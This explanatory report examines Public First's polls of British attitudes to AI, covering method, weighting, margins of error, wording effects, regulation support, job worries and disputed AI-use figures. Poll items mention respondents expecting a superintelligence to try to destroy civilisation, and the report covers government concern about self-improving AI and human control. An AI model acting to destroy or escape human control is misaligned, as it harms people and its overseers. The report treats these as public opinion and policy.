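# Jonathan Dupont and Public First on British public attitudes to AI

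## Jonathan Dupont, Public First and how its research is made

Jonathan Dupont is the partner for economics and impact at Public First, a research consultancy based in London. He and his colleagues wrote two reports, in 2023 and 2024, on how many people in Britain use artificial intelligence (AI), what worries them about it and what they want the government to do. Public First has also surveyed people about AI and their jobs, and has modelled what AI could add to the British economy. Technology companies paid for some of that work.

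Dupont came to the subject from economic policy. He was a parliamentary researcher and then an independent economic researcher before joining the think tank Policy Exchange in April 2014 as a research fellow for economic and social policy. His Policy Exchange profile lists *The Smart State*, a report on using digital technology to make government more efficient, and papers on abolishing tariffs, on aid spending and on industrial strategy. He also co-wrote two books on public policy, *Gridlock Nation* and *A Time for Choosing*.

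His signed comment pieces from those years deal with budgets, public sector pay, trade and aid. He has written much less on AI under his name alone. *Jonathan Dupont*, a speaker profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, lists two events on American attitudes to AI. The first took place on Capitol Hill on 21 May 2024. The second, on 13 May 2025, covered new polling and what it meant for lawmakers and business. Otherwise, his views on AI appear mainly in reports with several authors, and outsiders can't tell which parts he wrote.

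Those reports do contain opinions, though. In *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Wride and Ali (2023) begin by calling AI the likely next general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes most of the economy, as electricity did. They argue that AI had become useful in practice within the previous year. They also write that nobody yet understands how to make AI systems pursue only the goals people intend. These views may explain why their poll, which covers topics such as chatbots and homework, also includes a long series of questions on human-level AI and human extinction.

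### The firm and who pays it

Rachel Wolf and James Frayne founded Public First, which runs polls and focus groups, builds economic models and advises clients on how to present a policy case. Many of its senior people come from politics and government, and from more than one side. According to Public First's *People*, Wolf co-wrote the 2019 Conservative manifesto, and Andy Harrop, one of the firm's directors, ran the Labour-affiliated Fabian Society until 2024. Seb Wride, a co-author of both AI reports, has led the polling team since 2019.

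The firm has a company partnership with the Market Research Society and also belongs to the British Polling Council, an industry body that promotes openness about how pollsters work. Council members publish their methods and tables, which helps outsiders check a poll, but membership does not certify that the sample was good.

Public First is now part of the Stonehaven group, whose main business, Stonehaven, does policy, advocacy and communications work. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) announced on 27 March 2025 that it had advised Public First's shareholders on a sale to Stonehaven Global Holdings. *Public First joins Stonehaven Group to bolster international economics and policy expansion* (Bater, 2025) set out the terms in May 2025: the firms would keep their own brands and teams, Wolf would stay as chief executive and join the group's board, and Frayne would remain as an adviser. Public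 First was still part of the group in September 2026, when it listed the group's chief executive and executive chair among its senior team.

In that announcement Wolf said, "We founded Public First to help clients make the best possible arguments." This candid description is useful to keep in mind when reading commissioned research, which clients pay for. Public First displays the logos of Google, Microsoft and Meta among its clients. It also describes a study for TikTok that used surveys and a model to attribute €31 billion of economic output in the European Union to advertising on the platform. Its reports for Google and Microsoft, which model AI in the British economy, are similar. The web pages for those two reports list no authors. Dupont's job title makes it plausible that he worked on them, but it isn't enough evidence to credit him.

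A client can affect what readers take from a poll without changing any of the figures. The partner for the 2024 attitudes report was the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, which says its mission is to promote policies that speed up innovation. (ITIF calls the project a partnership and does not say who paid.) Ayesha Bhatti, an analyst at the center, wrote the foreword, which overstates the public's optimism about AI. In a passage about AI, she found it promising that a majority of adults were optimistic about "the technology", but that majority had said they were optimistic about technology in general. On AI itself, 39% expected it to make society better and 31% expected it to make society worse, with the rest unsure or expecting no effect. The headline of ITIF's press release, *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), fits those figures.

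### The attitude polls

The 2023 poll is the better documented of the two British studies. Dupont and colleagues surveyed 2,003 UK adults online between 8 and 14 March 2023, published a note on their method and named no client. Murphy (2023) released the full tables, along with those of an American poll, in *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

The 2024 polling is less well documented. The report draws on four polls across Britain and the United States and has no method note. Murphy (2024), in *New Polling on attitudes towards AI in the UK and US*, describes one of the British polls, of 1,010 adults between 2 and 8 May. ITIF gives a figure of over 2,000 UK adults, which would fit two polls of about 1,000 each, but the report doesn't show which respondents were asked which questions.

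*What does the public think about AI?* also has two 2024 versions, a PDF dated June (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) and a web edition dated July (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024). The author lists differ by one name, and a few numbers differ too. Optimism about technology is 56% in the PDF and 53% on the web, while regular chatbot use is 15% in the body of the PDF but 13% in its summary and on the web. The web edition's comments from British respondents also include one from a 45-year-old man saying that the United States must lead the world in AI, which presumably came from one of the American polls. These discrepancies don't change the broad picture, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of two or three points.

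| Year and country | Client or partner | Method | Sample | Named authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, UK | None named | Online poll | 2,003 adults | Dupont, Wride, Ali |
| 2023, US | None named | Poll | 2,053 adults | Murphy, for the tables |
| 2024, UK | Center for Data Innovation (ITIF) | Nationally representative polls | Over 2,000 adults; 1,010 in the poll of 2–8 May | Dupont, Baron, Price, Arena, Wride (PDF); Dupont, Ali, Price, Wride, Baron (web) |
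| 2024, US | Center for Data Innovation (ITIF) | Nationally representative polls | 1,007 adults in the poll of 1–3 May | Murphy, for the tables |

### How an online panel becomes "the public"

An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. A pollster invites some of them and gets a sample with, say, too many graduates in their thirties and too few retired men. Pollsters correct this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches known shares of the population.

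In 2023 Public First weighted responses by interlocked age and gender, region, and social grade, a scale of social class based on occupation. Interlocking means that each combination of age and gender, such as women aged 25 to 34, has its own target. If those women make up 6% of the sample but 8% of the population, each initially counts as 8/6, or about 1.33 people. These adjustments upset the regional balance, so the computer next scales the regions to their correct shares, and then the social grades. This pushes the age groups slightly off target again, so the computer repeats the steps until the sample meets all three sets of targets. Statisticians call this procedure raking, or iterative proportional fitting. The 2024 British poll that Murphy describes used the same three sets of targets, which makes the two years easier to compare.

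Raking can correct only for what is on the list, which leaves out education, past vote and how much somebody likes gadgets. Other pollsters use longer lists. J.L. Partners also set targets for education, ethnicity, vote at the last election and attention to politics in its polling for the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). How much the omission matters depends on the question. The 2024 respondents with degrees gave only slightly higher odds than others that AI could do their jobs, so weighting by education would barely have changed that result.

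A harder problem is that the people surveyed in a weighted group may differ from the people they represent. A man of 70 who fills in online surveys for fun is probably more at ease with computers than most men of 70, and giving him extra weight increases the error. The British Polling Council published the findings of an inquiry into election polling, which made the general point that pollsters needed more representative people within each weighting group as well as the right totals.

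Using an online panel is a problem for a poll about AI because internet use, which people need to join the panel, is related to what the poll measures. Suppose that 5% of adults are never online and that none of them has tried ChatGPT. The 32% of respondents who said in 2023 that they had used it would then represent about 30% of all adults. That correction is small, and the larger unknown is how much panel members differ from other internet users. The government's technology department, DSIT, added telephone interviews to its own tracker, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), to reach people who hardly use digital services.

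The main alternative is for researchers to pick panel members at random. NatCen, the National Centre for Social Research, used such a panel for a survey on AI in late 2024. It recruits members from people who have already taken part in random-sample studies such as the British Social Attitudes survey, so nobody can volunteer, and it interviews them online or by telephone. Some people refuse, and NatCen has to weight for that too, but it still chooses whom to ask at random. The usual calculation of sampling error assumes random selection, so it is only a rough guide for a volunteer panel.

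### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone can move a figure, usually at 95% confidence. For a share p in a sample of n people it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters generally quote that case. For the 2023 sample:

1.96 × √(0.25/2003) ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points.

A reported 50% therefore means roughly 48% to 52%. The margin shrinks to about 1.3 points for an answer that 10% of people chose. Subgroups have larger margins, so the margin for a reported 50% among 500 younger adults would be about 4.4 points.

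When two polls are compared, their margins of error combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so two polls of 2,003 people need to differ by about 3.1 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If a 2024 question went only to the 1,010 people in the May poll, its own margin is 3.1 points, and the change since 2023 has to reach about 3.8. The share expecting human-level AI by the end of the 2030s went from 49% to 47%, a change small enough to be chance. The share who thought AI was developing faster than they had expected rose from 38% to 54%, far more than chance would produce.

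Even these thresholds are a little generous, because weighting makes a sample behave like a smaller one by giving a few people's answers much more influence. J.L. Partners stated a margin of 3.4 points for its 1,021 respondents, where the simple formula gives 3.1, probably because it allowed for weighting. A simple random sample of about 830 people would have the same 3.4-point margin. A similar allowance would widen Public First's margin from 2.2 points to about 2.4. No formula covers errors from who joins the panel or how a question is asked.

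### Wording

Question wording can change survey answers much more than sampling does. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the field for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how a question frames the subject. They also include good tracking studies among the things the field lacks. A tracking study asks the same question repeatedly, and its value depends on keeping the wording the same.

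Public First's two reports do this only in part. In 2023, 45% supported and 24% opposed an AI in surgeries and hospitals that could diagnose people from the conditions they describe. In 2024, 38% supported and 35% opposed "using AI to diagnose patients". The seven-point fall in support is well outside the margin of error, but the shorter and colder description may account for much of it. A real loss of trust would probably also have shown up when the pollsters added that a human doctor would double-check every diagnosis, but support for that version was 76% in 2023 and 73% in 2024.

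Lists of agree-or-disagree statements also usually overstate support, because people tend to agree with a statement they are shown, especially if they have not thought about it much. In 2023, 61% agreed that it would be impossible to stop children using AI for homework, and more people agreed than disagreed that it should be banned for homework. A person can hold both views, but it would be odd to base a policy on them.

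By contrast, lists that ask people to tick everything that applies understate agreement, because respondents skip items they agree with, as Dupont and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. That year 49% picked rising unemployment from a list of risks, while 64% said they expected AI to raise unemployment when asked directly. The two questions differ in more than format, so format explains only part of the gap.

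The 2023 team had one good remedy, which was to ask the same question about humans. Only 20% would let AI companies train on any publicly available text or images, while 57% had no objection to a human learning from the same material. The comparison shows that the resistance was to AI in particular, which the first figure alone could not have shown.

Making people choose between two goals is another check on easy agreement. In 2024, majorities backed ten AI policies when they could judge each one separately. When asked to choose between keeping Britain at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if China took the lead, 39% chose the frontier and 43% chose responsibility. In a sample of 2,000, the margin of error on that four-point lead is about four points, so the result does not establish which side was ahead.

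## Opinion polls on AI risk and regulation

Curiosity was the most common feeling about AI in both of Public First's British polls, but negative feelings were somewhat more common in the second. In March 2023, Dupont and colleagues gave people a list of feelings, and 46% picked curious, 42% interested, and only 17% scared and 2% bored. People who described their feelings in their own words often sounded more worried than those figures suggest. In 2024, respondents were about a fifth more likely than the year before to choose negative emotions. This is a relative increase, so a feeling chosen by 17% in 2023 would have risen to about 20%.

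In 2024, more Britons expected AI to make things better for them personally (29%) than worse (18%), while 40% expected no effect, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI*.

### Fake images and the 2024 election

Public First carried out its 2024 polling before Rishi Sunak called that year's general election. Dupont and colleagues found that 53% of respondents were already worried about the effect of misinformation on the election, and 72% worried that somebody would use AI-generated content to manipulate an election. People worried most about fake images or videos made to damage someone's reputation, although unemployment was the risk they knew best.

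Just over half of respondents (53%) were not confident that they could spot fake AI content, and confidence fell with age. Conservative supporters mostly thought Keir Starmer would gain from misinformation, while Labour supporters mostly named Sunak. But respondents worried more about criminals, terrorists and foreign governments using AI to manipulate people than about any British party doing so.

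### Human-level AI and superintelligence

In both polls, Public First asked when somebody would first develop an AI as smart as a human, which it called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nearly half of respondents expected this by the end of the 2030s (49% in 2023 and 47% in 2024). Those totals seem to include people who thought it had already happened (21% in 2023 and 20% in 2024). If so, only about 27% of the 2024 respondents expected AGI to arrive between then and 2039.

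It is also unclear what respondents were predicting. In 2024, half of them said an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, which most technical definitions of human-level AI don't require. Dupont and colleagues note that the public's dates roughly matched those on prediction markets, but this may be a coincidence, because the two groups probably had different kinds of AI in mind.

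The 2024 poll added questions on superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Only 21% thought trying to create one was a good idea, while 51% thought it was a bad idea and 60% called it dangerous. Four in ten said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to do this.

The pollsters then asked people to suppose that a superintelligence arrived within thirty years. 70% thought it likely that someone would use it to create new weapons, and 38% thought it would actively try to destroy human civilisation. Fewer expected the benefits its developers hope for, with 27% thinking a radical acceleration of economic growth was likely and 16% an end to war.

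Only 40% wanted to slow development down, while 35% preferred the current pace and 10% wanted to speed up. This can be consistent with the answers above, because the question about pace concerned "advanced AI", a much broader category, and respondents were told to consider its benefits as well as its risks. Somebody who wants better medical software and no superintelligence could reasonably choose the current pace.

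### The extinction figures

In 2023 Dupont and colleagues asked how likely it was that an advanced AI could cause human extinction within a hundred years. The share who saw at least a 10% chance appears as 21% in the report's summary and as 27% in its main text. Both figures are correct. The first is a share of everybody in the poll, and the second leaves out people who gave no opinion. Dividing one by the other gives the share who did have an opinion:

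0.21 / 0.27 ≈ 0.78, or about 78% of respondents.

Out of every 100 people, about 78 gave an answer, and 21 of those 78 put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The summary gives this figure as a share of all respondents, but uses a different base for the "around half" who thought extinction highly unlikely, with a chance below 1 in 100. In the main text, that is half of the people with an opinion, which would be only about 39% of everybody.

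In 2024, 24% of respondents put the chance that a *superintelligence* would cause extinction above 10%. The three-point rise from 2023 is not evidence that fear grew, because the 2023 question was different and its figure included people who answered exactly 10%. The 2024 question is more useful for comparing dangers, since respondents judged several of them against the same threshold. About 14% put the chance of extinction from an asteroid above 10%, and about 34% did so for climate change.

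Polls with other wordings give very different results. YouGov has asked Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. Because the question stayed the same, these figures are much better evidence of a change in opinion than the two from Public First. A December 2025 YouGov survey found that 75% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. That figure is not comparable with the earlier series, because people can be concerned about a danger that they consider unlikely or rank well below nuclear war.

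In Public First's 2023 poll, 49% of respondents said they were worried about AI over the next fifty years, compared with 83% for a major international war and 77% for climate change. When asked which dangers carried a real risk of causing a breakdown in civilisation, 20% chose AI, which came last on the list.

### The rules people say they want

Support for regulation was strong from the start. In 2023, 62% backed a new government agency for AI models, similar to the one that regulates medicines. This is quite a demanding proposal if people took the comparison literally, since a company can't sell a new medicine in Britain until a regulator approves it. The agency had majority support in every group Public First examined, including both sides of the Brexit vote and people with very different views on extinction. Few people wanted to let AI's developers (21%) or its users (16%) decide which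 uses are permitted.

In 2024 the pollsters offered a longer list of policies. For each one, people could say that it should happen now, might become necessary later, or was a bad idea. A majority wanted immediate action on each of ten policies. Two of these concerned help for workers, and the table shows the other eight, along with a ban on research.

| Policy in the 2024 poll | Wanted it now |
|---|---|
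| Clear marking of AI-generated content | 76% |
| Legal liability for AI companies when their technology has bad results | 70% |
| Disclosure of details such as training data and safety testing | 68% |
| An intergovernmental body to monitor AI safety and security | 68% |
| A ban on exporting advanced AI to hostile governments | 65% |
| Tracking of data centres and advanced chips | 63% |
| Regular global conferences on AI progress | 61% |
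| A ban on AI-generated content in political campaigns | 57% |
| A ban on new AI research | 17% |

A ban on AI research was the only policy that more people called a bad idea (40%) than wanted now. Around half of respondents were still open to a ban at some point, so roughly a third must have chosen the "later" option. In 2023, 20% called a ban a good idea and 42% wanted the government to spend more on AI research. Together, these answers suggest that most people want AI research to continue under much tighter rules.

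### Whether support survives a cost

The 2024 poll asked about those policies without mentioning any drawbacks. Labelling AI content sounds as if it has none, and holding "AI companies" liable is easy to support. Two other questions in the poll partly tested how firm the support was.

The first found 56% agreeing that the country should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. ITIF gave this result some prominence in its press release. It is weak evidence against regulation, because hardly anyone would object to avoiding unintended consequences. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 32% wanted both caution about new laws and immediate compulsory labelling, which 76% supported (76 + 56 − 100 = 32).

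In a forced choice, 43% chose responsible development and 39% chose the technological frontier, while 18% didn't know. This question is a better test because the responsible option came with the warning that it could mean slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead. The 43% is well below the 68% to 76% who backed the most popular rules.

But the forced choice measured support for a general slowdown, so the 43% doesn't show how many people would still support those rules after hearing the drawbacks. The question did not mention labelling, liability or disclosure, and Britain could introduce all three without giving up the frontier. It also combined two drawbacks, slower progress and Chinese leadership, so nobody can tell which put people off. The comments suggest that China mattered a good deal. People who chose the frontier gave fairly similar reasons, mostly about falling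 behind other countries, while those who chose responsibility gave a wider range.

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that a majority backed close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development and innovation. The question did not mention a foreign rival. Comparison with the earlier survey is rough, because the two are two years apart and use different wording, but it fits the idea that the British public will accept slower innovation and is much less sure about losing to China.

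### Medical diagnosis

Support depended on conditions most clearly in the questions on medical diagnosis. In 2024, 38% supported using AI to diagnose patients, 35% opposed it and 27% were unsure. Support rose to 65% when Dupont and colleagues specified that patients could choose whether to use the system, and to 73% when they specified that a human doctor would double-check the result. Over two-thirds were opposed if patients had no choice.

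More than half of the 62% who had been opposed or unsure supported the system with a doctor's check. Original supporters can account for at most 38 of the 73 points of support, so at least 35 must have come from that 62%. Some original supporters must have turned against a compulsory system, because opposition would have reached only 62% even if everyone who had been unsure had joined the original opponents.

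The 2023 poll opened with a more favourably worded question, which 45% of respondents initially supported and 24% opposed. Their later answers followed the same pattern, with 70% opposing compulsion.

Accuracy was the main worry in both years. In 2023 respondents generally wanted an AI to be right at least 90% of the time before hospitals and surgeries used it, but only 34% thought human doctors were that accurate. In King's College London research on AI in healthcare, people consistently trusted doctors more than AI, but they trusted a doctor's judgement less when the question described the doctor as being at the end of a long, busy shift.

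Older people use AI less, but they seem more willing than younger people to accept it in medicine. The same research found that 49% of people aged 18 to 24 opposed the clinical use of AI, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. When the Office for National Statistics asked which tasks people would trust AI to do, 29% of those aged 70 and over said they would trust it with diagnoses and treatment decisions, compared with 13% of those aged 16 to 29 (ONS, 2026).

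If a doctor has to check every diagnosis, AI saves less of the doctor's time, which is one of the main reasons for using it. Public First did not ask whether people would still want the check if it meant a longer wait.

### What Public First concludes

The 2024 report contains few recommendations. The clearest is that people need a choice over how and where they encounter AI if public support is to last. Amy Price, who co-wrote it, went a little further in ITIF's press release, saying that people were uneasy because AI seemed opaque to them, but that they soon accepted it if a human stayed involved and they understood what it was for. Her explanation fits the medical results well, but it treats public opinion mainly as a condition for getting people to use AI. The poll found 70% support for making AI companies legally liable, but neither Price nor the report argued for a liability law.

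The difference in emphasis is greater in Public First's *Google’s Economic Impact in the UK* (2026), which Google commissioned. It recommends that the government "continue to take a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". Businesses should feel able to experiment within "clear guardrails", and existing regulators should give practical guidance for their own sectors. None of the report's five recommendations for government calls for labelling, liability, disclosure or the new AI regulator that 62% supported in the firm's 2023 poll.

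The Google report does not flatly contradict the poll from three years earlier. A guardrail could be a labelling law, and the report is about helping people and businesses use AI, so there was no obligation to revisit the poll. Still, a minister who read only the report would learn little about how much regulation Public First's respondents had asked for.

### Attitudes in 2026

British opinion of AI has become more negative since Public First's last attitudes poll. The best evidence comes from an ONS survey of 3,510 adults in Great Britain in June 2026, in which 38% thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024. Another 13% thought it had more benefits, and 43% thought the two were equal. ONS draws its sample at random from people who have completed earlier official surveys, which avoids the main weakness of volunteer panels, though only 40% of the sample responded.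 ONS added self-driving vehicles to its description of AI between the two surveys, but this is unlikely to explain a 13-point rise.

Answers to a second ONS question suggest that the new sceptics had previously been undecided. The share who agreed that AI would benefit them barely moved, from 38% in November 2023 to 36% in June 2026. The share who disagreed almost doubled, from 14% to 27%, while the share with no view either way fell from 47% to 37%. ONS did not follow the same individuals, so it can't show who changed their minds, but a shift from undecided to doubtful is the simplest explanation. The difficulty of telling whether news or information is fake remained the leading concern, picked by 81% of those asked how AI could affect their own lives for the worse.

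Commercial pollsters found the same trend. In September 2026, after a week of prominent warnings about AI risk, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising concern. Ipsos (2026) found anxiety about technology in Britain at a record level that month. A Deltapoll survey for King's College London (2026) found a smaller shift, with the share who saw more risks than benefits rising from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026.

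Three in five Britons have a negative view of AI companies, as Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

### Party politics and Burnham's call for human control

In Public First's polls, views on AI regulation differed little by party. Majorities of each party's voters backed a new regulator in 2023, and every party's supporters were split over China in 2024. A politician could therefore propose general AI rules without much risk of offending one party's supporters.

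The parties' voters differ more over taxing AI and using it in policing and welfare. YouGov found that 47% of Britons would support a tax on work done by AI and 20% would oppose it. Among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green, 55% to 58% supported it. Conservative voters favoured it by 38% to 27%, and Reform UK voters were split, 34% to 31%. In its British Social Attitudes research, NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more likely to think that AI's benefits outweighed their concerns. People with authoritarian views were keener than libertarians on facial recognition in policing and on AI that decides who can claim welfare.

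Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the question of control more urgent on 30 November 2026, when he told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). His immediate concern was AI that improves itself. He read from a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that nobody knew how far this would go. The MP Liam Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

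Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The public would probably like the principle. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, 72% said they would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. But approving a chatbot's purchases is very different from controlling an AI that designs its successor, and people's views on the first are weak evidence of which rules they would accept for the second.

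Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, expects 2027 to be a very important year for AI regulation and reports that Burnham wants Britain to lead the way. An international agreement would meet only part of the demand that Public First found. In 2024, 68% wanted an international body to monitor AI now, and the same share wanted companies to disclose their training data and safety tests now. Parliament could require that disclosure without waiting for other countries.

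## Surveys of job worries and AI use

British worries about AI and unemployment were high when Public First began polling on the subject, and they hardly changed over the following year. In March 2023, Dupont and colleagues found that 64% of UK adults expected AI to increase unemployment, while 20% expected no overall effect. They also found that 57% thought governments should try to stop AI or robots taking over human jobs, and 29% thought they should not. In 2024, 66% expected higher unemployment and 56% wanted governments to act. Both differences are within the margin of error, so views on jobs did not measurably change, even though many more people in 2024 said that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

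### National worry and personal expectations

Far fewer people expected to lose their own job. In 2023, 40% of workers thought an AI could do their job better than them within ten years, but only 30% thought the job would disappear completely if that happened. In 2024, Dupont and colleagues found that 24% expected their job to disappear. Similar shares thought they would take on other responsibilities (28%), oversee the AI (29%) or work fewer hours (29%). The fall from 30% to 24% is larger than chance would usually produce, but different wording may explain it. The 2023 question was about what would happen if an AI could do the job better, and that condition does not appear in the 2024 write-up.

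People can expect AI to cause mass unemployment and still feel safe in their own jobs without contradicting themselves. If AI eliminated one job in ten, unemployment would rise very sharply, but nine in ten workers would keep their jobs.

The 2024 poll also asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely it was that an AI could do their job as well as them within twenty years. The average was 4.3 overall, 5.22 among people aged 18 to 24, and 2.99 among those aged 65 and over. It varied little by income. Respondents thought computer programming, routine manufacturing and customer service were the easiest jobs to automate. They were less convinced that AI could replace scientists, musicians, actors or doctors.

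In 2024 only 5% of respondents picked higher wages for workers from a list of important benefits that AI could bring. Wages came last, while higher productivity was one of the most popular choices. Lists like this understate how many people agree with each option, but that can't explain the difference in ranking. Respondents seem to have expected AI to make the economy more productive without making workers better paid.

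King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) found similar expectations. The pollster Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over for it in April 2026. Asked who would gain most from AI's economic benefits, 65% said wealthy investors and large companies, and 6% said workers whose productivity improves. On jobs, 57% thought AI would eliminate far more than it created and lead to widespread unemployment, while 17% thought it would create at least as many as it eliminated. The 57% is lower than Public First's 66%, but the King's College statement was much stronger, so the difference is not evidence that worry has fallen.

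That survey also showed a gap between national and personal worry, with 69% of the public worried about the economic impact of job losses but only 38% of workers worried about AI replacing their own job. King's also surveyed 506 senior business decision-makers. Of those whose organisations used AI, 22% said they had already made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of it.

DSIT (2026), a much larger survey by the government's technology department, covered 30,698 adults at randomly chosen addresses. It found that 63% saw job losses as a risk of AI and 71% agreed that legislation was needed to prevent AI from replacing jobs. The 71% is much higher than the 56% who wanted government action in 2024, but part of the difference may come from DSIT's use of an agree-or-disagree question, which usually overstates support.

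Retraining is popular, although most workers don't expect to need a new career. In 2024, 60% of Public First's respondents thought the government and companies should offer retraining to "people like me", and 42% of workers were interested in formal training on AI tools. In the King's survey, 29% of all workers and 44% of those aged 16 to 29 thought AI was likely to make them retrain for another career during their lifetime. 52% of all workers thought it unlikely.

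### How many people use AI

Surveys of AI use are hard to compare because "use" can mean anything from trying ChatGPT once to working with it every day. In 2024, Dupont and colleagues found that 13% of adults regularly used a chatbot (15% in the body of the PDF edition), but 35% of workers had used one at work at least once.

Public First's later figures come from its work for Google. Public First's *AI Works* (2025) evaluated training pilots that Google ran and included two national polls of workers on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). The firm then polled 5,578 UK adults, including 3,784 workers, for Google between 20 March and 2 April 2026.

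| Date | Who | What they had done | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Adults | Tried ChatGPT | 32% | Dupont and colleagues |
| 2024 | Adults | Used a chatbot regularly | 13% or 15% | Dupont and colleagues |
| 2024 | Workers | Used a chatbot at work | 35% | Dupont and colleagues |
| August 2024 | Workers | Used generative AI at work | 28% | Public First, for Google |
| March 2025 | Workers | Used generative AI at work | 34% | Public First, for Google |
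| November 2025 to March 2026 | Adults | Used generative AI in the last three months | 59% | DSIT |
| March–April 2026 | Workers | Ever used AI at work | 82% | Public First, for Google |
| March–April 2026 | Workers | Used AI at work at least monthly | 73% | Public First, for Google |
| April 2026 | Workers | Used AI for work at least a few times a month | 46% | King’s College London |

### Did use at work double in a year?

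Google's headline finding from the 2026 poll was that AI use at work had more than doubled in a year. In *Unlocking Britain's next era of productivity*, Kate Alessi (2026), who runs Google's UK business, reported a rise from 34% to 73%.

These two figures measure different things. The 73% is the share of workers who use AI at least once a month, while the 34% is probably the share who had ever used generative AI at work. One of the 2025 charts is labelled "have used generative AI tools at work", and CNN (2025) reported that the other two-thirds had never done so. Stanton (2025), in *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity*, wrote that 34% of workers "use generative AI", which could mean either.

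This mismatch understates the rise in Public First's own data. If the 34% includes everyone who had used AI at work at all, the comparable figure for 2026 is 82%. Frequent use also rose, from roughly 26% of all workers using generative AI several times a week (about three-quarters of the 34%) to 59% using AI weekly in 2026. Daily use rose from about 15% (44% of the 34%) to 28%.

A more serious problem is that the 2025 question was about generative AI, while the 2026 figures are for "AI tools", a broader category that could include features in a search engine or an email program. Public First's earlier figures also show little sign of rapid growth. The share of workers who had used these tools at work was 35% in the 2024 attitudes poll, 28% that August and 34% in March 2025. Use is unlikely to have fallen by seven points in a few months, especially as the August question covered more than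 chatbots, so changes in sample and wording must be able to move these figures by several points. Such changes could account for some of the rise from 34% to 82%, though probably not all of it.

Another of the 2026 figures can't be right as written. Public First says that 88% of the population had used an AI tool and that 65% had begun in the past year. That would leave 23% who had used AI before spring 2025, fewer than the 32% who had tried ChatGPT two years earlier. The 65% may instead be the share of people using AI at work who had started doing so in the past year. In that case, about 29% of workers (35% of the 82%) were already using it by spring 2025, fairly close to the 34% that Public First measured then.

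Other surveys found much less use. King's polled workers only a few weeks after the Google poll and asked about chatbots, Google's AI search mode and AI features built into other software. Even with this broad definition, 46% used AI at least a few times a month, 33% weekly and 15% daily, compared with Public First's 73%, 59% and 28%.

DSIT's random sample gives a result closer to King's. In that sample, 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, and 54% of those users had used it for work, which is about 32% of all adults. If about 61% of DSIT's sample were workers, as in the King's survey, then roughly half of workers had used generative AI for work in that period (0.32 / 0.61 ≈ 0.52).

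Public First's figure for use outside work also looks high, with 57% of adults using AI at least weekly. In DSIT's survey, 75% of recent users, or about 44% of all adults, used generative AI weekly for any purpose. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons used AI weekly. Some of these gaps come from different definitions, but Public First's figure is the highest each time, and its online sample may have contained too many keen users. Use at work has clearly grown since 2025, but around half of workers is a safer estimate for spring 2026 than three-quarters.

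### The AI Works pilots

Google launched AI Works to find out whether training would get more people to use AI. According to Google's *AI’s potential to tackle the UK’s productivity puzzle*, its pilots involved 1,700 people. Google recruited them through two groups of schools (LEO Academy Trust and Lift Schools), the trade union Community, and Enterprise Nation, a small-business network. Public First surveyed participants before the training, immediately afterwards and three months later.

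The training was short and practical. School staff, for example, learned how generative AI works, where it makes mistakes and how to write a good prompt, and then looked for tasks in their own jobs that suited AI.

| Group | Training | Daily AI use before | Daily AI use three months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| School staff | One 2.5-hour workshop, then up to six optional 45-minute online sessions | 19% | 47% |
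| Union members | Three one-hour sessions, with optional individual help | 9% | 29% |
| Small-business staff | Five one-hour webinars and four half-hour sessions, or one full day | 29% | 60% |

Public First's 2026 study for Google charts the same results as rising from 18% before training to 36% after for school staff, from 10% to 30% for union members and from 20% to 40% for small businesses. According to a note under the chart, some after-training values are illustrative and based on words such as "doubled" and "tripled". The table above uses figures from the original evaluation.

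The pilots had no comparison group of similar people who received no training. In Public First's two national polls, the share of workers using generative AI rose from 28% to 34% over roughly the same period, which suggests the general trend was too slow to explain the results. But the people in the pilots were not typical workers. The union members, for instance, had volunteered, and people who sign up for an AI course may be about to start using AI anyway. Google could have tested this by training half the volunteers immediately and the other half three months later.

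Many of the school staff also dropped out of the surveys. There were 506 responses before the training and only 104 three months later. The share using AI daily rose from 19% to 47%, but the number fell from about 96 to about 49. In principle, all 49 could have been daily users before the training, and the rise could have come entirely from less keen colleagues ignoring the last survey. This is very unlikely, but the school figures cannot rule it out, so they establish little on their own.

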